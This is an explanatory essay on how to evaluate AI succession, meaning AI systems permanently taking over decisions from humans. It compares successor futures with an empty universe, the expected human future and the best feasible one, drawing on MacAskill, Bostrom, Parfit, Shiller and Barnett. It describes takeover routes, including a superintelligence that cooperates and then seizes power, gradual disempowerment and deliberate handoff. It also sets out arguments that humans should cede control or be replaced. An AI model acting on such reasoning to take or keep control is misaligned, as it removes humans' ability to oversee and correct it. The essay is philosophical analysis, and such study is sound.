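# Judging AI Succession Against an Empty Universe, the Expected Human Future or the Best Feasible Future

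## What AI succession means and the three futures it can be compared with

AI succession is a lasting change after which AI systems, not humans, decide what happens, whether or not humans survive. The successor is the AI system or AI civilisation that takes over that role. Philosophers, AI researchers and commentators disagree about whether such a change could ever be acceptable. Calling a future acceptable means comparing it with another future, the baseline. Some of the disagreement arises because people use different baselines, often without saying which.

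The same AI successor can pass or fail depending on the future it is compared with. One imagined successor is a civilisation of AI systems that spreads from Earth over many star systems and lasts for billions of years. Its members are conscious and moderately happy, but their lives fall far short of the best lives the same resources could support, and most of the matter and energy within the civilisation's reach benefits nobody. This successor passes when compared with a universe with no civilisation in it, since moderately happy lives seem better than none. It may pass or fail when compared with the future that humans would probably have produced, because humans might have done much better, wasted just as much or died out early. It fails by a wide margin when compared with the best future humanity could have reached.

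### What counts as succession

The definition of AI succession depends on who decides, so it needs a clear account of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the writing on loss of control never establishes what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then to reliably achieve them. People who live comfortably under AI rule and get most of what they ask for, but have no say in where their society is going, have lost much of their ability to set goals.

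Control also comes in degrees and at different levels, so a group can lose it over lesser matters and keep it over the most important ones. A government that lets AI systems run the tax office, but could take the job back next year, has not brought about succession. Succession means that the decisions that shape the long-run future have passed to AI systems and will stay with them. Not every loss of human control is a succession, either. Chin and colleagues point out that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If AI wrecked the institutions through which people make collective choices and nothing replaced them, nobody would be in control, so there would be no successor to judge.

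The phrase "AI replaces humanity" conflates two losses. The first is loss of control, in which humans no longer direct the future. The second is loss of human experience, in which humans are no longer among the beings whose lives make the future good or bad, typically because no humans exist. A person can welcome either loss without welcoming the other. Control successionism is the view that human judgement should not direct the future. Its mild form amounts to hoping for better government, say by AI institutions that nobody can bribe, while its strong form holds that humans should not direct even their own lives. Experiential successionism is the view that a universe of AIs, with no humans or other organic life, could have moral worth, perhaps more than a human future.

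Succession as defined above always involves loss of control, but it may or may not involve loss of human experience. That difference can decide the whole verdict if the AI systems are not conscious. Total hedonistic utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasant over unpleasant experience. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* states that unconscious AIs have no intrinsic moral value on this theory. If they ruled over living humans, the human lives would still count, but if they ruled alone, the universe would be morally as empty as if there were no civilisation at all. The imagined successor is conscious by stipulation, but someone would have to find out whether a real one was.

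### Violent, gradual and consensual succession

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a range of theorised routes to AI succession. At one end, a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then suddenly seizes power. At the other, AI systems gradually replace humans across economic, political and social life until they have control.

The sudden seizure is the violent case, though it need not kill everyone. The gradual case needs no plot, because machines become the more competitive option for work, decisions and even companionship, and people and institutions keep choosing them. Chin and colleagues summarise an account by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) in which incentives pull the economy, culture and states away from what humans want until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. They also summarise Bales (2024), who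 distinguishes three things AI systems might do to humans, which are to exercise power over them (domination), undermine their power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement comes closest to succession, and it can happen while people are rich, healthy and otherwise left alone.

Consensual succession happens through a handoff, in which humans deliberately transfer high-stakes decisions to AI systems. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for a handoff, provided humans first have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden motives, are good at moral philosophy, are willing to change their minds, and have already handled lower-stakes jobs well, such as running a company. One route would be to give AI systems political rights. Digital minds could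 become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, much as each generation takes over from its parents without anyone ordering it. Another route would be a bargain between human factions, each so sure it is morally right that it expects wise AIs to agree with it.

Gradual and consensual succession overlap more than their names suggest. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that one good kind of handoff would look a lot like the gradual loss of control that others fear, with AI systems taking more and more decisions because they are better at them. The main difference would be that the AIs are morally scrupulous in the good case and short-sighted profit-maximisers in the bad one. It is also hard to tell whether people have consented when power moves in many small steps and nobody votes on the overall change. Bentham's Bulldog replies that even a slow handoff would include some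 discrete choices, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system. That seems right, but a society could have few real alternatives left by the time it faces such a choice.

How a successor came to power also doesn't determine how good its future will be. A violent takeover could produce a happy civilisation, and a peaceful handoff could produce a wasteful one. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) allows that a society run by AI systems could reach a future close to the best possible if those systems arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. Since the definition of succession doesn't tell us whether it would be good or bad, judging it requires comparing the resulting future with an alternative.

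### The three baselines

The empty-universe baseline is a future in which no civilisation descended from Earth exists, so a successor's future only has to be better than nothing to pass. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* gives the example of a giant asteroid that kills everyone alive and also removes any chance of a later civilisation. The post treats the case for preventing an AI catastrophe as quite distinct from the case for stopping the asteroid, because an AI takeover may well leave a civilisation made up of AIs.

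The expected-human baseline is the probability-weighted average of the possible futures if humans keep control, including the chance that they die out. Bentham's Bulldog uses this baseline explicitly, arguing that for handoff to be desirable, "it must only beat the alternative", which may be rather poor.

The best-feasible baseline is the future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) places it at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

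The empty universe, the expected human future and the best feasible future usually set a low, a middle and a high bar, but the order of the first two depends on how we expect people to behave. Someone who expects a human-run future to contain more misery than happiness, because of how humans would treat animals or digital minds, should rank that future below an empty universe. In that case, a successor could be better than the expected human future and still be worse than no civilisation at all.

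### Expected value and the total view

The expected-human baseline is an average over futures that have not happened, and the standard way to take such an average is expected value. List the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the results. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, supposes for illustration that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that its future, if it survives, will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. If failing to survive is worth zero, the expected value is

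0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08,

or 8% of the best feasible future. No single future in the example is worth 8%. An expected value is a summary of a spread, and a small chance of something superb can make up much of it.

In these numbers, MacAskill counts misaligned AI takeover, meaning takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from the ones their makers intended, among the futures of roughly zero value, alongside extinction. That is a reasonable simplification for comparing the gain from surviving with the gain from flourishing, but using it to judge succession would assume an answer to the disputed question of how much a successor's future is worth. It also means that the 20% is not an estimate of how likely humans are to die out while still in charge.

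Calculating expected value requires a separate account of how good each outcome is. A common one in this debate is the total view, on which a population's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Suppose one world holds 10 billion people at a wellbeing of 8 each, and another holds 100 billion at a wellbeing of 1. The totals are 80 billion and 100 billion, so on the total view the second world is better, even though everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the first. The total view also gives a unit of wellbeing the same weight in a conscious AI as in a human, which is why it appears so often in arguments that succession might be fine.

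Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two of its rivals. On critical-level views, a life adds value to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and subtracts value if its wellbeing falls short. With a threshold of 2, the first world in the example above scores 10 billion × (8 − 2) = 60 billion and the second scores 100 billion × (1 − 2) = −100 billion, so the ranking flips and the larger world becomes worse than an empty one. On variable-value views, the value of a population depends on some combination of its total and average wellbeing.

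The judgement that the imagined successor is clearly better than an empty universe assumes that moderately happy lives are better than none. On a critical-level view with a demanding threshold, moderately happy lives may not be good enough, and a huge civilisation of such beings would then be worse than an empty universe.

### The value scale

To say that a successor falls "far short" of the best feasible future, we need to know how much better one future is than another, as well as which is better. The value scale therefore sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, with futures worse than extinction below 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. Under this definition, a universe of happy AIs with no humans left isn't automatically 0, and its place on the scale is open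 to argument.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define what it means for one future to be "twice as good" as another. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and near-term extinction is better than having the other for certain. By the same expected-value calculation as before, with extinction valued at 0, the gamble is worth half as much as the better future. So if the gamble is better than the other future, that future must be worth less than half as much as the better one.

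The same idea gives every future a number. The method, described in the notes to MacAskill's collected edition of the essays, compares a future with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The future's value is the *p* at which the two are equally good. Someone who thinks the imagined successor is as good as a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 95% chance of extinction values it at 0.05. For a future worse than extinction, the method instead compares extinction with a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and the terrible future otherwise. At the *p* that makes these equally good, the terrible future's value is −*p*/(1 − *p*), which is −1 when *p* is 50% and −9 when *p* is 90%.

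A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. These cut-offs are only for convenience. Moving from 10% to 20% adds as much value as moving from 45% to 55%, even though only the second move crosses a cut-off.

A future's place on this scale depends on one's moral view, so two people who agree on every fact about a successor can still place it at opposite ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a free and peaceful society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who stay within the solar system. They put it at 0.0001 on a view where value keeps growing with the amount of good in the world, because so much of the cosmos goes unused, and at 0.8 on a view where value levels off.

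Someone who judges a gamble better than a certainty is saying which one to hope for. Such a judgment is also easy to misread as advice. MacAskill stresses in his notes that a person can hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to choose it, for example because nobody may take such risks with other people's lives. Measuring futures this way does not commit anyone to the view that the right act is always the one with the best results.

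Some moral views do not allow the measurement. The method assumes that any two prospects can be ranked or are equally good, that the rankings are consistent with one another, that mixing the same third outcome into both sides of a comparison never changes the result, and that no outcome is so good or so bad that probabilities cannot balance it against others. A person who holds that no amount of AI happiness could make up for even a tiny risk of losing humanity rejects the last assumption. A person who thinks a small human future and a vast AI one cannot be ranked, even as equally good, rejects the first. Others deny that futures are good or bad from an impartial standpoint. Moorhouse and MacAskill set most such views aside without calling them unreasonable. People who hold these views may still be able to judge a successor against an empty universe, or against one particular human future,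 if their view ranks the two. The expected-human baseline is the hardest for them to use because calculating an average requires numerical values.

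## Comparing the successor with an empty universe

A successor passes the comparison with an empty universe if its future contains more good than bad. Any score above 0 on the value scale passes, whether it is 0.0001 or 0.9. Suppose a civilisation of AI systems contains a trillion minds with a wellbeing of 2 each and 300 billion miserable minds with a wellbeing of −5 each. On the total view, the good adds up to 2 trillion and the bad to 1.5 trillion, so this civilisation is better than an empty universe. If the miserable minds were at −7 instead, the bad would add up to 2.1 trillion and the civilisation would be worse than an empty universe.

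An empty universe is an odd comparison for a violent takeover. The killing of eight billion people doesn't count against the successor if everyone also dies in the alternative. Anyone who objects that the killing matters is probably comparing the takeover with a future in which those people live.

### What counts as good

"More good than bad" means different things on different theories of wellbeing. On hedonist views, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count, so a future containing only an unconscious successor scores zero, however large the successor grows.

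On preference views, a life goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants, however trivial. A conscious machine that wants to make paperclips, and makes a great many, therefore has a good life. An unconscious machine that achieves its goal is a harder case. If satisfied preferences count whether or not anyone feels them, such a machine adds some value to the universe. Someone who objects that this would give even a thermostat interests can require that the preferences belong to a conscious being, in which case the unconscious successor adds no value. Without that requirement, a single system that fills a galaxy with paperclips would be better than an empty universe, though it might count as only one satisfied being rather than trillions.

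On objective-list views, some things make a life better whether or not the being wants or enjoys them. Examples in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) include meaningful relationships, noble character and aesthetic appreciation. An unconscious successor might do well on knowledge or achievement, if the list includes them, but it is hard to see how it could appreciate beauty. A conscious, cheerful successor could rate lower on an objective-list view than on a hedonist one if, for example, its members never formed a friendship or finished anything worth doing.

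All of these scores cover every being in the successor's future, and the ruling AI may be only a small part of it. An AI's life can go well, and achieving its aims can make the world better, but neither guarantees the other. On hedonist views, an unconscious AI that wanted to fill the cosmos with happy creatures, and did, would produce a future better than an empty universe. A contented AI that ran its factories on the labour of miserable minds could easily fail to do so.

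### Parfit's two wars and Bostrom's supercluster

The habit of comparing the future with nothing comes from arguments about human extinction. In the best known, summarised in EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expects most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the smaller war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is greater. In a world of eight billion, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people and the larger one another 80 million. The larger war would also prevent every later generation from existing, and most of the people who could ever live have not been born yet.

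Parfit was right about what most people think. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which researchers put versions of his question to 1,251 members of the British public. One group compared no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the greater difference, even though it kills 20% of people, compared with 1% in Parfit's version.

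Parfit's judgement makes sense if the absence of future generations is a loss even though nobody is left to miss them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that some of our moral judgements need a principle "about the quality and quantity of the lives that are lived", and not about what is good or bad for the people our acts affect. He admits that he didn't find a fully satisfactory one. Simply adding up wellbeing leads to what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion, that a future with enough people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a future of excellent lives. That problem is less pressing when the alternative is an empty universe, because a person can reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that barely good lives are better than none.

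Bostrom put numbers on the loss. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars, that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Dividing gives

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at a time. If a life lasts roughly a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ lives, or some 10²⁹ per second. A more cautious estimate, with ten billion biological humans around each star, still gives more than ten trillion lives per second.

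Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk that humanity never settles other galaxies matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so never settling them would lose far more than settling them late. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, which is roughly why he says that cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years. Later writers have mostly kept this focus on failure. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, authors who use that phrase now typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion, for example after an asteroid has wiped out humanity.

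Not everyone accepts that an empty universe is a loss. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that, other things being equal, a world in which she doesn't have a third child is exactly as good as one in which she does. If the same is true of whole civilisations, a universe that stays empty is no worse than one full of happy AIs. If miserable lives still count as bad, a successor could be worse than an empty universe but not better. Bostrom considers a related view, on which extinction is bad only for its effects on people who exist at some point anyway. On his figures, it would shorten six billion lives by an average of about 40 years, a disaster he puts in the same range as world poverty or disease. People who hold this view can find an AI takeover terrible, but what the AIs do with the galaxies afterwards will hardly affect their verdict.

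### Takeover replaces one civilisation with another

Parfit's larger war and the asteroid both leave nobody behind. In a 2024 reply to Bostrom, the researcher Matthew Barnett observed that AI systems capable of displacing humanity would probably build their own civilisation rather than leave the universe empty. He also suggested that aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral for utilitarians, a stronger claim that depends on comparing the AI civilisation with the human one.

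The loss from human extinction depends on what replaces humanity. If an asteroid ends a human future worth 0.10 on the value scale, the loss is 0.10. If an AI civilisation worth 0.04 takes over instead, the loss is 0.06. If that civilisation is worth 0.10, there is no loss in long-run value, and if it is worth more, there is a gain. Parfit's principle is compatible with this because it concerns the quality and quantity of lives and leaves open whose lives they are. If we added a fourth outcome to his three, in which a war kills every human but leaves a flourishing machine civilisation, it would not obviously be the worst.

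Barnett thinks that applying Bostrom's argument to AI confuses existential risk with the risk of replacement by another form of life. That is a fair criticism of people who move straight from one to the other, but it is less fair to Bostrom's own text, which defines an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to its potential. An AI civilisation would be intelligent life from Earth, and Bostrom's larger estimate already consists entirely of minds running on computers. However, his assumption that the lives would be worth living does not transfer to an AI successor. He defends it by saying that any civilisation able to settle the supercluster would probably be able to provide at least minimally good conditions. It seems reasonable to add that humans would want to provide them, but an AI successor might be just as able to and have no interest in doing so.

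The natural reply to Barnett is that a universe left to a valueless successor is no better than an empty one. If the machines feel nothing and create nobody who does, then on hedonist views their cities and starships have no value, and the arguments about extinction apply after all. People who expect this often think of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal. On this view, joy, curiosity and consciousness are things humans happen to have and care about, and a machine could become extremely good at steering the world without any of them.

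Other evidence suggests that an AI successor could be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived more than about 530 million years ago. If consciousness has arisen more than once, it may commonly arise in complex minds. Many scientific theories also tie consciousness to how a system processes information, which a computer could copy.

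The octopus evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because octopuses and humans evolved under the same constraint. An animal has to learn and act with one brain, and pain and pleasure may be how it learns. Engineers usually train an AI system with a separate procedure that adjusts it according to a score. The system doesn't receive the score as an input, so it doesn't need to feel pain when it does badly. This makes it risky to draw conclusions about machines from animals, though it doesn't show that AI systems can't be conscious.

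Some of Barnett's critics argue instead that any good experiences an AI civilisation had as a by-product of its work would be tiny compared with what a civilisation could achieve by deliberately creating good lives. That may well be true, and it matters a great deal when the alternative is a human future. But a tiny amount of good is still more than none, so the argument makes no difference when the alternative is an empty universe.

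### Danaher and Rees on who comes after us

Some authors welcome artificial successors because they want there to be somebody after us. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* starts from two thought experiments by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. In the first, you live a full life but know that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after your death. In the second, nobody dies early, but everyone has become infertile and the people now alive will be the last. Scheffler expects that either discovery would fill us with despair and make many of our projects pointless. For example, we would have little reason to spend a career looking for a cure for cancer if nobody would be around to need it. He concludes that the meaning of our lives depends partly on a "collective afterlife", the continued existence of other people after we die.

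Danaher argues that these others need not be human. In the infertility case, people grieve for the end of humanity and not just for their own families, so he thinks what matters is that somebody carries on with a similar outlook, values and projects, whether or not they are genetically linked to us. He tests this by rerunning the first thought experiment with human-like androids as the next generation, and expects us to feel the same dismay on learning that a disaster will destroy them. He relies on readers sharing that reaction, and says that those who don't share Scheffler's are unlikely to be persuaded by the rest of the argument.

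Only the first half of Danaher's case rests on there being something after us rather than nothing. The second half compares artificial offspring with the future that humans would otherwise produce. He claims that they would be a better route to a collective afterlife than biological children, partly because they could survive long voyages between the stars without air or water. He doesn't propose giving up on biological children, and allows that the two routes could run in parallel. Nor does he argue that the artificial offspring should be in charge.

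Danaher's standard also differs from a sum of wellbeing. He focuses on the benefit to our own lives now, and the offspring must resemble us enough to provide it, with abilities within or slightly beyond the normal human range. On the total view, a civilisation of blissful superintelligences with no interest in anything humans ever cared about would be much better than an empty universe, but it would contribute little to Danaher's collective afterlife.

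Danaher responds to the worry that artificial offspring might be unconscious by arguing that we can never observe another person's experiences, so we infer them from behaviour, and should do the same for machines. But we also know that other people have brains like ours and came about in the same way. A machine trained to imitate human behaviour would act as if it had feelings whether or not it did, so its behaviour is much weaker evidence. If Danaher's offspring felt nothing, they might still comfort the people who expected them, but on hedonist views the universe would be no better than an empty one.

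In Faggella's summary of his interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors. The real tragedy for him would be squandering the chance of a far more diverse and potent future, rather than losing our species. The interview's title alone seems closer to the empty-universe baseline, because it makes consciousness the condition for stepping aside, and on hedonist views consciousness is what separates a successor from an empty universe.

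But a chance can only be squandered if something better was available, so the summary implies a much higher standard than an empty universe. So does "step aside", which is advice to people who could carry on. For them, the alternative to a conscious successor is a human future. To support the advice, Rees would need to show that the machines would do better than we would, which their being conscious wouldn't establish by itself.

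### How empty the alternative would be

Even if no civilisation descended from ours survives, another might use the space. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that no other civilisation will settle part of it before we could arrive. On Earth, a pandemic that killed every human would leave the other animals alive, and one of them might eventually evolve into a species that could build a civilisation.

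An AI that expands through space could take away these chances. Suppose that, after a human extinction with no AI takeover, there is a 30% chance that aliens or a new species would make use of our region, and that their civilisation would be worth 0.1. The "empty" future is then worth

0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

more than a future that stays empty for ever. An unconscious AI that fills the region with machinery and keeps everyone else out produces nothing and destroys that 0.03, so it is worse than human extinction. A dull but mildly pleasant AI civilisation worth 0.02 would beat a truly empty universe and still lose to the one we would actually leave behind. The correction applies only as far as the AI spreads and keeps others out. A valueless AI that never left the solar system would take little from distant aliens, though it could still prevent a new species from evolving on Earth.

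The correction can also favour the AI, since nobody knows whether the aliens would be kind. If a later civilisation would produce misery on balance, an AI that kept it from spreading would do some good without intending to.

### Successors worse than nothing

A conscious successor can be worse than an empty universe if it creates enough suffering, and it could do so without being cruel. Pain seems to have evolved because it steers behaviour effectively, and an AI in charge of vast numbers of worker systems might use it for the same purpose. Humans feel some empathy for one another, probably because it helped their ancestors live in groups. An AI with no equals to get along with might have no use for empathy, and so no reason to avoid a painful method that worked slightly better than a painless one.

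Danaher is more hopeful, suggesting that artificial beings could have internal systems that warn them of threats without their feeling pain. If such a design worked as well as pain, even an indifferent AI might choose it. How much suffering to expect also depends on what suffering requires. An indifferent AI could create enormous amounts of it without noticing if very simple programs can suffer, but suffering would probably be rarer if it requires something more specific, such as a particular kind of self-model.

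Some moral views make the danger much greater. Suppose the value of happy lives levels off as their number grows, but the badness of uncompensated suffering keeps adding up. If the happiness in a civilisation can never be worth more than 1,000 units and each galaxy contains one unit of such suffering, the civilisation becomes worse than nothing once it passes 1,000 galaxies, however happy nearly everyone in it is. Parfit rejected such views because he thought they lead to absurd conclusions. People less troubled by those conclusions have reason to fear any very large civilisation, human or AI.

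A conscious successor could therefore be better than an unconscious one, but it could also be worse. Someone might give a conscious successor a two-thirds chance of being worth 0.03 and a one-third chance of being worth −0.09. Its expected value is then 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so on a hedonist view this person should prefer an unconscious successor, worth 0, at least if it kept nobody else out.

### When nothing is the real alternative

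The comparison with an empty universe describes a real choice when humans are likely to die out anyway. If an unstoppable asteroid were on its way and engineers had time to leave behind a self-sustaining AI civilisation, they would only need to ask whether it would be better than leaving nothing, or than whatever might evolve or arrive later. In less extreme cases, the comparison depends on how likely humans are to survive. In MacAskill's example, the expected human future is worth 0.08, but cutting the chance of survival from 80% to 1% would reduce it to 0.001. A successor worth 0.01 would be better than the expected human future only at the lower chance of survival.

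Comparing the successor with an empty universe is also useful for ranking failures. Developers who might lose control of their AI systems may still be able to influence what happens if they do. On the total view, a successor that fills space with suffering would be the worst result, and an expanding AI of no value would usually be worse than a human extinction that left room for others. A successor whose members had decent lives could be better than either. Developers might therefore try to ensure that an AI they failed to control would at least not create minds that suffer. How much effort they should divert to this from preventing a takeover depends on how good a future humans would have made.

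## Comparing the successor with the human future we should expect

A successor passes this comparison if its future is better than the average of the futures humans would probably produce. The standard therefore depends on how well we expect humans to do. Someone who puts the expected human future at 0.5 on the value scale should reject a successor worth 0.1, while someone who puts it at 0.05 should prefer that successor. Each new doubt about humans lowers the standard, but many of these doubts apply equally to AIs, and those don't help the successor.

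The humans in this comparison would also have access to advanced AI, so the question is whether AI systems would do better in charge than as advisers and workers.

### What the estimate has to include

The estimate starts with the chance that humans die out. The figures in MacAskill's earlier example are close to his own views, since he puts the chance of survival above 80% and the value of the future, if we survive, below 10% of the best feasible one. The two numbers are linked, though. A world that needs saving from catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated, as MacAskill points out, so its future is probably worth less. Suppose safety work raised the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, but the extra surviving worlds were worth only 0.05. The expected human future would then rise from 0.08 to

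0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.085,

instead of to 0.09.

The estimate also depends on who holds power and how far they act on moral reasons. "Humans keep control" covers both a world of democracies and a world under one dictator, which could have very different futures.

Values change as well. Bentham's Bulldog expects that, over long periods, the values that spread best will be the ones that last. These may have little to do with what people care about now, or with what is good. So the human future won't be run by people like us unless someone finds a way to preserve today's values, which would also preserve today's mistakes.

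The treatment of animals and digital minds could matter more than all of this, because there could be so many of them. Almost every sentient being alive today is a wild animal, and most people have never thought about whether wild animals' suffering matters. Digital minds could outnumber humans by a far greater margin. If people treated them as badly as they now treat farm animals, the expected human future could be negative. How much suffering that would take depends on how we weigh it against happiness. In draft work, MacAskill gives suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. At a weight of five, a future with five units of happiness for every unit of suffering is worth no more than extinction. He also expects humans to miss chances to do good more often than they create something terrible, which is one reason his estimate of the future's value is low but positive.

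### How far people will aim at the good

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine moral motives in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They start from the view that a mostly-great future is a narrow target, which people would probably miss unless they aimed at it. They then ask whether most people with power would form an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. They conclude that this "looks unlikely", but don't give a probability.

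People already agree on many things, such as the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. A hedonist with enough power might make lives constantly blissful, while someone who values satisfied preferences might see little worth in a blissful being that no longer wants anything. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set off from the same spot. They must still be close together after ten metres, but a small difference in direction will put them far apart after a hundred miles.

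Past moral progress is weak evidence too. Much of it happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do any of this, and people kill some 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not do it either, if their makers design them never to complain.

Advice from superintelligent AI would correct many factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, but it is less clear whether it would change what people want. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and most people might use AI advisers in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if there is an objectively correct moral view, it would probably strike most people as alien, so they might learn it and still not care. They add that if there is none, people who start with different moral views have little reason to arrive at the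 same one, however long they reflect.

Another hope is that extreme wealth would make people generous, because once they had everything they wanted for themselves, they would spend the rest on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But they reinvest most of their income, and their giving is perhaps 20–50% of what they spend, according to a note in MacAskill's collected edition. Even so, some selfish wants have no natural limit. A person could always want another galaxy for their collection, or a larger monument than their rival's.

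Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. If most people wanted a pleasant, familiar utopia and a minority were total utilitarians, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have every other reachable galaxy. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between groups that always want more resources, because neither can give up resources without losing much that it values. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people who always want more resources as among people in general. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of those competing for distant galaxies, and most of those galaxies would still go to others.

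Even this could go wrong if a small group held all the power, because there might be nobody to bargain for the right moral view. Bargaining also makes threats possible. A person who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Carrying out a few such threats could cancel a great deal of good.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to 5–10% after further work. With an 80% chance of survival, his estimate puts the expected value of the human future between 0.04 and 0.08. His relative optimism leaves aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which he calls "a big caveat" in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a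 near-best future?*, his summary of the essay.

These figures set a low bar, but they don't show that a successor would clear it. If a great future is a narrow target for humans, it is a narrow target for AIs too, and AIs that weren't aiming at it would probably miss. A successor therefore needs some particular advantage over humans, and writers who favour AI succession, or don't mind it, have suggested several.

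### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Some think the successor's advantage is that we could design it. In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Shiller argued that humanity should bring about its own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can use its resources.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, and it will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices.
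2. We should make the lives of future generations much better whenever we can do it "at a comparatively low cost to ourselves", and it doesn't matter if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
3. Human lives are far from as good as lives can be. We age, want things we can't have, act against our own interests and are cruel to one another.
4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would support better lives if we spent them on artificial beings.

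Shiller concludes from these premises that once we can design beings whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should let humanity come to an end and devote the resources to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller takes the first premise for granted and spends most of his effort on the second. He supports it with a more widely accepted principle, that we shouldn't take a small benefit for ourselves if future generations lose far more. Most of us think it wrong to keep heating the planet for profit. Yet our choices affect who is born, and many of the people who suffer would never have lived if we had chosen differently, so they can't complain that we made them worse off. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a future with less wellbeing over one with more. Shiller argues that failing to choose a much better future looks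 wrong for the same reason. One could reply that we may leave history on its present course but may not make it worse, though he doubts that there is a fixed course when so much depends on our choice.

His second argument for the principle is that nearly every large policy does some harm and some good in the distant future. If the harms counted and the benefits didn't, we could hardly ever justify doing anything.

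The phrase "at a comparatively low cost to ourselves" softens the conclusion considerably. Shiller rules out violence and suicide, and imagines a gradual end in which each generation is smaller than the last and the final humans have their artificial descendants for company. People who want children could still have them, and a few small human communities could remain for the sake of diversity. He leaves open whether replacing ourselves would be an obligation or merely the decent thing to do.

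The most obvious objection is that we could improve humans instead. Medicine has already removed much of the misery of earlier centuries, and it might one day slow ageing or treat cruelty. Shiller replies that our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and that our faults come from complicated interactions between genes and surroundings, so removing one fault might cause another. He expects starting again to be easier. He adds that even perfected humans would need food and space, so the same resources would support more wellbeing in artificial beings.

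The second part of this reply assumes that improved humans would keep something like their present bodies. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that some people might upload their minds to computers and alter themselves in many ways. An uploaded person wouldn't need farmland, so if humans could do this, much of the gain in efficiency would be available without replacing anyone, though whether the result was still a human future would be debatable.

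Shiller's comparison is also uneven, because he imagines successors designed to order and sets them against humans much as they are.

Shiller accepts that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. They might deny that we can create artificial minds, or say that we could never know whether we had. He calls this reasonable but precarious, since a better science of consciousness could remove the objection. The doubt also matters when comparing expected futures. If there were an even chance that the artificial beings felt nothing, a hedonist would have to halve the expected value of replacement.

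### Barnett's argument that human control may be no better

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett compares a future shaped by human preferences with one shaped by AIs that don't share those preferences and that nobody designed to be good. He concludes that on the total view it is unclear which would be better, because few humans aim to maximize total wellbeing.

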